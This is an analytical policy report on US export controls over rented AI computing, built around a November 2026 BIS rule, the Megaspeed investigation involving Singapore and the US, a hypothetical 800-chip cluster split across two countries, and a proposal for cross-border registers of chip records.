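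A recommender also has to be trained on what users click on, so a good training detector could flag work that the rule allows.

Traditional recommenders should still be recognizable. They look up entries in enormous tables of users and products, which strains memory more than arithmetic, while language models mostly multiply large grids of numbers. A provider might see that difference in the readings the chips already produce. But it will be harder to see in newer recommenders that borrow from language models, and those are the most likely to need thousands of advanced chips.

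Kimpson's method seems the best fit for the exemption. A provider could record ByteDance's ranking software at work and investigate anything that departed from the recording. However, Kimpson found that the method can fail without warning if the operator runs training during the reference recording. The provider would therefore need to be sure that the customer was running only exempt work at the time, and would probably have to make a new recording whenever the software changed substantially. Researchers would also need to test the method on real recommenders.

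### Will large training runs stay conspicuous?

Epoch AI expects the largest training runs to stay in big data centers for the rest of this decade, because the companies that can afford them can also afford efficient sites. In December 2025 it estimated that the largest runs over the ordinary internet used about a thousandth as much computing as the leading runs. The amount used by internet runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, against fivefold for the leading runs, and would take five and a half years to catch up if both trends continued. Epoch AI doubts that volunteers could gather enough chips to sustain that growth.

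The November threshold leads to a similar result for a company that rents. At 40% of theoretical speed, a site just below the threshold performs about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations in 100 days. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly the size of the largest in 2025, would need more than 190 such sites, none of them linked in the legal sense. Somebody would surely notice that many sites, but a run of 10²⁵ operations would need only four.

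Critics of thresholds expect useful models to need fewer operations over time. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, the number of sites would fall from 190 to eight after three years. Ansari adds that developers can use more computing for each answer instead of for training. In Ansari's hypothetical example, an ability might take 10²⁶ training operations in one model but only 10²⁴ in another that reasons for longer. Existing training thresholds, including the EU's, do not count inference.

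The November rule does count it, so this objection applies less to that rule. But inference is much easier to spread out, because each question can go to a different site and the sites don't need to exchange anything.

The line between training and inference is also getting harder to draw. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the developer uses the scores to train the model. Epoch AI reports that one such project, INTELLECT-2, used more than 800 groups of machines, and that producing the attempts took four times as much computing as the training. A perfect detector would have labeled 80% of the project's computing as inference.

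The two sides are partly talking about different dangers. Epoch AI's argument concerns the most capable models at any given time, which will probably stay easy to notice for some years. The critics' argument is stronger for a fixed level of ability, such as helping to design a biological weapon, because reaching that level takes less computing every year. A threshold could therefore help the United States keep its lead over China and still fail to keep a particular dangerous ability out of reach.

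Researchers could test this by recording, each year, the smallest training run and the fewest chips at one site that anyone has used to match the abilities of the best models of December 2026. They would have to record the computing used to produce answers separately. If matching those models still takes thousands of chips in one place in 2029, the threshold will have held up well. If a developer matches them using a few unlinked sites, each below 12,000,000 TPP, the critics will have been right about fixed abilities. To judge the American lead, researchers would also need to know how far such models trail the best ones of 2029.

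A company could test one part of the dispute sooner. It could train the same model twice, using 10²⁵ operations each time, once at a single site and once across several distant ones, and publish the difference in quality and cost. The two runs would cost about $20 million in total at the price in the Osaka contract, if the chips ran at 40% of their theoretical speed.

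## What a regulator must know at the same time

A regulator could have a perfect count of the computing at every data center and still not know whether anyone needed a license. The regulator would also have to know which customer was using the computing and which parent company owned that customer, all on the same day. Different companies in different countries usually hold these facts. Even two governments investigating Megaspeed, the Singapore firm that rented computing to Alibaba's unit, found them hard to put together.

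### Two investigations of one company

C4ADS, citing press reports, describes Megaspeed as the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, with $4.6 billion of imports from 2022 to 2025. *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request*, from EconoTimes, puts the figure at $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion since 2023 for more than 136,000 chips, or roughly $35,000 per chip.

In 2024 the US Commerce Department found suspicious activity while monitoring for chip diversion and began investigating Megaspeed for possible export violations. It disclosed this only in November 2026, in a joint statement with the Justice Department, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Nvidia learned of the government's interest fairly early. Its general counsel, Tim Teter, has told lawmakers that a US authority, which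 he did not identify, asked for records on Megaspeed late in 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed*. Apex, Alibaba's unit, and Megaspeed knew the terms of their own agreement, including the advance payments, which the press described in detail in 2026.

In February 2025, Singapore's police and customs service opened their own investigation into several companies, including Megaspeed, that they suspected of making false declarations to the sellers when they bought servers. No foreign government had asked for the investigation, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). The US government was trying to answer a different question, which was where Megaspeed's chips had gone.

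In May 2025 Commerce asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. On June 24 BIS officers inspected Megaspeed with its chief executive, Alice Huang, present. Singapore's police interviewed Huang the same day and took her passport because she did not live in Singapore.

The Ministry of Home Affairs says Singapore first learned of US interest in Megaspeed through this inspection. Singapore had helped to arrange the visit, so the request for it was presumably the first notice. By then the American investigation was at least several months old. Investigators have good reason for secrecy, because a company that hears about an investigation can move its servers. But for about four months, Singapore's police were investigating Megaspeed without knowing that American officials were too.

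The servers in the Singapore case had passed through the country on their way to Malaysia without entering the local market. The police wanted to know whether the servers had then gone elsewhere, contrary to the declarations. An inspector in Singapore could read Megaspeed's papers but could not count servers in Malaysia or beyond.

The police therefore needed records from abroad, especially from Supermicro, an American server maker. The ministry says that Supermicro gave limited cooperation, and that Singapore asked the US authorities for help on July 7, 2025, and repeated the request several times from September. Sixteen months after the first request, it had received little. This is Singapore's account, and the Justice Department may have wanted to protect its own criminal investigation, which it had taken over from Commerce after the June inspection. Singapore had Megaspeed's chief executive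 and her passport, but it could not compel Supermicro to cooperate, as the American government could.

The handover to the Justice Department is in dispute. According to 黃 (2026), in *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查*, the New York Times reported that Commerce had halted its inquiry after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators and cited approval from a senior Commerce official. Commerce officials denied that anyone senior had interfered or told investigators to share information with Nvidia. The Department of Justice (2026) said in its online introduction to the joint statement that it wanted to "address inaccurate information circulating".

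### Findings and allegations

In February 2026 Singapore's police concluded that they had too little evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offense over the declarations. But they found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role at Megaspeed. They gave her a stern warning, barred her from returning and handed back her passport, and she left on February 26. Their investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues. None of the six has been in Singapore since it began, which limits the police's ability to question them.

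A finding of insufficient evidence does not establish innocence, particularly when the police were still waiting for a supplier's records. The finding also covered only one person and one kind of offense. The police did not clear Megaspeed, and they were not investigating whether a Chinese company used Megaspeed's chips remotely, because Singapore does not enforce American export controls.

The US government has not publicly found that Megaspeed diverted any chips. When BIS put Megaspeed, Apex and five other companies on the Entity List on November 23, 2026, it cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the rule does not state that a diversion had occurred, or identify which chips might have reached unauthorized users or through which sites. As of December 7, neither the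 US nor Singapore had charged Megaspeed. Singapore had charged four other people and four companies since February 2025, some of them over false statements in server purchases.

Megaspeed says its business is lawful and denies wrongdoing. It says Alice Huang left in August 2025, more than a year before press reports of her relationship with Nvidia's chief executive made the case famous. According to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026), the company has hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips and verify its compliance with export controls. The census would be useful evidence if the firm publishes serial numbers and locations, but it would only show where the chips are now. An investigator also needs to know who was logging in to them in 2024.

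The evidence on ownership is also incomplete. C4ADS describes a web of ultimate beneficial owners who "may have ties" to China. Even if someone proved those ties, a Chinese individual's stake would not by itself meet the headquarters test, which is based on a parent company. For the computing that Megaspeed rented to Apex, Apex's parent, Alibaba, is more important. The Entity List entry for Apex does not name Alibaba, so an operator that checks its customers only against the list would not learn of the connection.

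Company names can also make it hard to tell which company is which. BIS listed "7Road International" as another name for both the Singaporean and the Thai Megaspeed companies. It listed PT Megaspeed International in Malaysia, although "PT" is the usual prefix for an Indonesian company. BIS has also suspended its rule on majority-owned affiliates until January 10, 2027 (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). Until then, a new company that Megaspeed owns outright does not automatically inherit Megaspeed's restrictions.

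### Chips that arrived after the "no sell" decision

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* that Bloomberg found Megaspeed had imported $787 million of Nvidia chips after Nvidia cut it off. That is about 17% of the $4.6 billion.

This does not prove that Nvidia broke its own ban. Nvidia sells many of its chips to server makers, which sell complete machines to customers like Megaspeed, and some orders may already have been on their way. The amount is close to the $804 million of Blackwell modules that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary ordered from Aivres, according to internal records that Reuters reviewed, though that may be a coincidence. A "no sell" list at Nvidia works only if server makers know about it and apply it to every affiliate, and there has been some doubt about whether the restriction covered Megaspeed's affiliates at all.

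The US government could have acted sooner with the information it had. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US blacklists Megaspeed* that officials from four departments had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List for months, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent explained the delay by saying "commerce has the pen". The Commerce Department has not given a full public explanation. So part of the delay came from disagreement within Washington, which better records from Malaysia or Singapore would not necessarily have resolved.

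### Nine facts and who holds them

The Megaspeed investigators were looking for basic facts about each cluster. The table lists the nine that matter most for a rented cluster.

| Fact | Who usually holds it | Whose law can compel it | How fast it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the chips | Operator; Nvidia, if the chips report their position | Host country | Days, by truck |
| Owner of the chips | The owner's accounts; its lenders | Owner's home country | A day, by sale |
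| Operator | Landlord; power company | Host country | Weeks or months |
| Customer's ultimate parent | The customer; company registers | Every country in the chain of ownership | Days, by selling or adding a company |
| Remote end user | The customer; sometimes a reseller | Home countries of both | Minutes, by sharing a login |
| Volume of computing | Each provider, for its own machines | Host country; provider's home country | Hours |
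| Purpose | The customer's engineers | Customer's home country | From one job to the next |
| Payer | Banks; the provider | Countries where the banks are | One payment |
| Staff with control | Operator's and customer's login records | Countries where the staff work; their countries of citizenship | Minutes, by changing a password |

The third column does not name the United States, although it may be the home country of an owner, a provider or a bank. For a cluster like INF Tech's in Jakarta, the United States can compel records mainly from the companies that sold the machines. It can also ask for the other records as a condition of a license, which is probably its best source of information while the buyer still wants more chips.

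Officials can look up some of the facts that change slowly, such as who runs a building. The facts that matter most for remote use change quickly and tend to be in private login and billing systems. A formal request to another government can take far longer than the work it concerns. Singapore's request for help with Supermicro had been open for 16 months by November 2026. The Chinese developer in the hard-drive case replaced its Singaporean subsidiary with a Malaysian company in less than a year, and then trained its model. An investigator who started from the subsidiary's contract would have been looking at the wrong company by the time the answer came.

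The regulator needs facts that were all true on the same date. Suppose Malaysia records the owner of some chips in January, the operator reports its customer in March, and BIS looks up the customer's parent in June. All three answers could be correct and still describe an arrangement that never existed, if the chips or the customer changed owners in between.

Counting chips has the same weakness. If an auditor finds 10,000 chips in one warehouse on Monday and 10,000 in another on Friday, someone could have moved them in between. Comparing serial numbers would show whether the chips were the same. Nvidia's assurance that it eventually identified substantially all of Megaspeed's chips is much more convincing if the company matched serial numbers.

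A regulator rarely needs all nine facts. The remote-use part of the November 2026 rule depends mainly on the sites, the volume, the customer's parent and the seller's knowledge. Purpose also matters if the provider claims the exemption for recommender systems. The payer is not part of the legal test but is still one of the best clues, because even a shell company with local directors and a local address needs someone to pay its bills.

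### 800 chips in two countries

Tan warns that developers could spread a training run over several clusters and hide their owners behind shell companies. A hypothetical case shows how small the difference between a lawful and an unlicensed arrangement can be.

A data center in Japan and another in South Korea each buy 400 new H100s in January 2027, from different server makers. Neither country is among the five for which BIS added a license requirement by destination. Both data centers rent their chips to the same reseller in Singapore, which rents all 800 to a Dutch company whose ultimate parent is in Shanghai. The Dutch company uses them to train a language model, so the exemption for recommender systems does not apply.

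An H100 has a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,832:

One site: 400 × 15,832 = 6,332,800 TPP

Both sites: 800 × 15,832 = 12,665,600 TPP

Each site is well below the threshold of 12,000,000, but together they exceed it by about 5.5%. The table shows how the result changes, assuming neither site has any other customer from a country of concern.

| Connection between the sites | Customer's ultimate parent | What the server makers know | License needed for the sale? |
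|---|---|---|---|
| None | Shanghai | All the facts | No |
| The sites share work and copy data as one system | Shanghai | All the facts | Yes |
| The sites share work and copy data as one system | Shanghai | Nothing about the customer or the other site, after proper checks | No |
| The sites share work and copy data as one system | Toronto | All the facts | No |
| Only the customer's own training software | Shanghai | All the facts | Unclear |

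#### The connection

The rule counts sites as linked if they are networked to work as a unified whole, so whether these two are linked probably depends on the reseller's software. If customers log in to each site separately, there are two clusters of 400. If one control panel sends each job to whichever site has free chips and keeps copies of the data at both, the arrangement looks a lot like one cluster of 800.

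The reseller could add that control panel in a software update, which would push the arrangement over the threshold without moving a chip or changing a contract. The change of use would then require a license. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the owner, the operator or "other party making the transfer" would need to get it. Here that could be either data center or the reseller, which made the change but has never possessed the chips. If the data centers don't know about the update, the reseller may be the only company that knows a license is needed, and it might argue that it is not a party to the transfer.

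The last row of the table is harder to judge. The Dutch company could use a method like DiLoCo to train one model at both sites without the operators' help, and BIS has not settled whether the sites would then count as linked.

#### The parent

If the Dutch company's ultimate parent were in Toronto, the sale would not need a license under this provision, even if every engineer worked in Shanghai. The customer's status could also change during the rental. If a Shanghai company bought the Toronto parent in March, the data centers would be serving a customer from a country of concern from then on, and their operators might first learn of the purchase from the news.

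A seller or provider can ask the Dutch company for its ownership chart. To check the chart, the seller or provider might have to trace the owners through registers in several countries, some of which do not publish shareholders' names. Even a truthful chart goes out of date, so the contract should require the company to report any change of parent.

#### The server makers' knowledge

Each server maker sees an order for 50 servers with eight chips each. If it asks about the customer, it may learn about the reseller and perhaps the Dutch company, but it has no particular reason to learn about the other data center. If one firm had supplied both sites and seen the same reseller's name in both orders, it would have had an obvious reason to ask whether the orders were connected. BIS could then infer knowledge if the firm had deliberately avoided asking.

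This gives an evasive customer a reason to use separate suppliers. It also means that BIS could correctly find that the two sites were linked, that the parent was in Shanghai and that the total was over the threshold, and still be unable to show that either sale was unlawful. BIS could require a license if the use of the chips later changed. But if the sites were linked from the first day, it would have to argue that somebody in the chain of rentals had transferred the chips knowing the facts.

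#### Getting the evidence

The Japanese and South Korean governments could each obtain a copy of a contract with a Singaporean reseller for 400 chips, which would look ordinary. The Dutch company register would help identify the parent company. The reseller has the most useful records because it knows about both sites and the customer, and probably about the connection between the sites.

Singapore's police might be able to seize that file if they suspected the reseller of lying to a server maker about the machines. They suspected something similar in the Megaspeed case. If nobody had asked the reseller and it had kept quiet, there might be no false statement to investigate. Good questions from suppliers therefore matter even when the customer lies, because the lie can give police in the reseller's country grounds to open their own case.

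The customer could avoid the problem by giving up 43 chips, or about 5% of its computing power. The remaining 757 would have a combined TPP of just under 12 million. So a regulator could spend a year gathering records in five countries and reduce the training run only very slightly. The effort makes more sense as a way to find much larger arrangements that use the same method. BIS might reasonably start with resellers that rent at several sites, whatever the size of each contract.

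### How much BIS can check

BIS has few people for this work. According to Tan, assessments by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, show that BIS is already stretched thin enforcing the rules on hardware alone. Its fiscal 2024 budget for all its work, from chips to machine tools, was $191 million. Megaspeed's reported imports were worth about 24 times as much. At that time, BIS had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. The administration has since asked Congress for considerably more money, so these figures are probably out of date, but the number of large data centers in the region has also grown.

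As a rough guide to the work, an investigator in the invented case would need two rental contracts, the reseller's contract, an ownership chart, two sellers' compliance files and someone who could read the reseller's software settings. That is a lot for an arrangement involving 800 chips, and Megaspeed had 170 times as many.

黃 reports that in the joint statement, the Trump administration counted six investigations of alleged chip smuggling worth billions of dollars, with 17 defendants, and record fines in export control cases that were 18 times those under Biden. These are real results, although one or two very large penalties could account for most of the increase in fines. They mostly concern smuggling, where investigators can trace physical shipments. Remote-use cases depend on logins and contracts, and the November rule on remote use had not yet taken effect when the two departments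 published those numbers.

The November rule passes much of the work to sellers and data centers through its due-diligence duties. Tan expected any cloud control to do this, and thinks it would raise providers' costs. The duties will save BIS some effort, but someone still has to verify that sellers and data centers are doing their checks properly. BIS will also have to decide license applications, and existing large rentals to Chinese companies all face the same deadline in February 2027. If there are many applications, the officials who know most about remote use will spend their time on companies that came forward rather than on those that didn't.

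A small agency would do best to inspect selectively. It could look first for a provider with one dominant customer, a reseller too small to afford its orders, a large payment before the chips arrive, or a site that suddenly stops reporting its chips' location. Megaspeed reportedly showed at least one of these signs, the large early payment, in 2024. BIS began investigating the company that year but did not put it on the list until November 2026.

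### Comparing records across borders

C4ADS blames gaps in coordination between jurisdictions for part of the flow of chips to China. It calls for "sustained coordination between BIS and regional partners" and for companies to treat compliance as an ongoing obligation. Egan and Heim's proposed international body for computing would be one place for governments to coordinate. Singapore and the United States have agreed to keep discussing Megaspeed and work out practical arrangements for inspections, but they have not published a plan for shared records.

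Nuclear inspectors have long dealt with a similar problem. When a country exports nuclear material, it reports the shipment to the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the receiving country reports what arrived. The agency compares the two reports and asks questions if they differ. A chip register could do the same with serial numbers. Singapore would report that 100 servers had left for Malaysia, and Malaysia would report whether they had arrived. The police in the Megaspeed case were trying to establish almost exactly this through individual requests.

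Rented computing would need a second kind of record, because renting it does not move hardware across a border. A workable entry might list the site, owner, operator, direct customer, end user, ultimate parent, peak TPP, and the dates when these details applied. It would not need the customer's code or data.

The entries would also need a common code for each company, so that officials did not have to guess whether two similar names meant the same firm. Finance already has the Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code that companies need for many financial trades. Its public database records the ultimate parent that each company reports. The code would have helped somewhat with a name like 7Road International. But companies supply the information themselves and can decline to name a parent for certain reasons, so a company determined to hide its parent still could.

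Governments could compare such records without showing each other everything. Suppose Japan and South Korea each have a list of customers' codes.

1. Each government scrambles its own list with a secret key and sends it to the other.
2. Each scrambles the list it has received with its own key.
3. The order of the two scramblings makes no difference to the result, so a customer on both lists ends up with the same final code.

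The two governments learn which customers they share and very little about the others. They can then add up the chips for the shared customers only.

In the invented case, this comparison would show 800 chips under the reseller's code. If the reseller had ten customers, that total would not show how many chips any one of them was using. The two governments would find the Dutch company only if the data centers had made the reseller disclose its customers, or if Singapore joined the scheme and collected that information. A register that left out resellers would therefore miss the cases where it was most needed.

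Persuading host countries to take part is the harder problem. The information is commercially valuable, and a Malaysian official may suspect that American cloud companies would benefit from knowing their rivals' customers. The reported contact between Nvidia's lawyer and Commerce's investigators will make this harder, even though Commerce denies any interference. A host country could also expect complaints from China, which might treat the register as help with enforcing an improper foreign law. These are good reasons to share only matches, keep the records with a body that no single government runs, and limit in writing what anyone may use them for.

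The exchange would also have to work in both directions. Singapore let BIS inspect Megaspeed but says it got little help when it then asked about an American supplier. If Washington wants foreign governments to hand over customer records, it could start by answering such requests and giving Malaysia the importers' names that its trade minister asked for on December 1. Malaysia would still have to start keeping customer records before it could fill in its half of the register.
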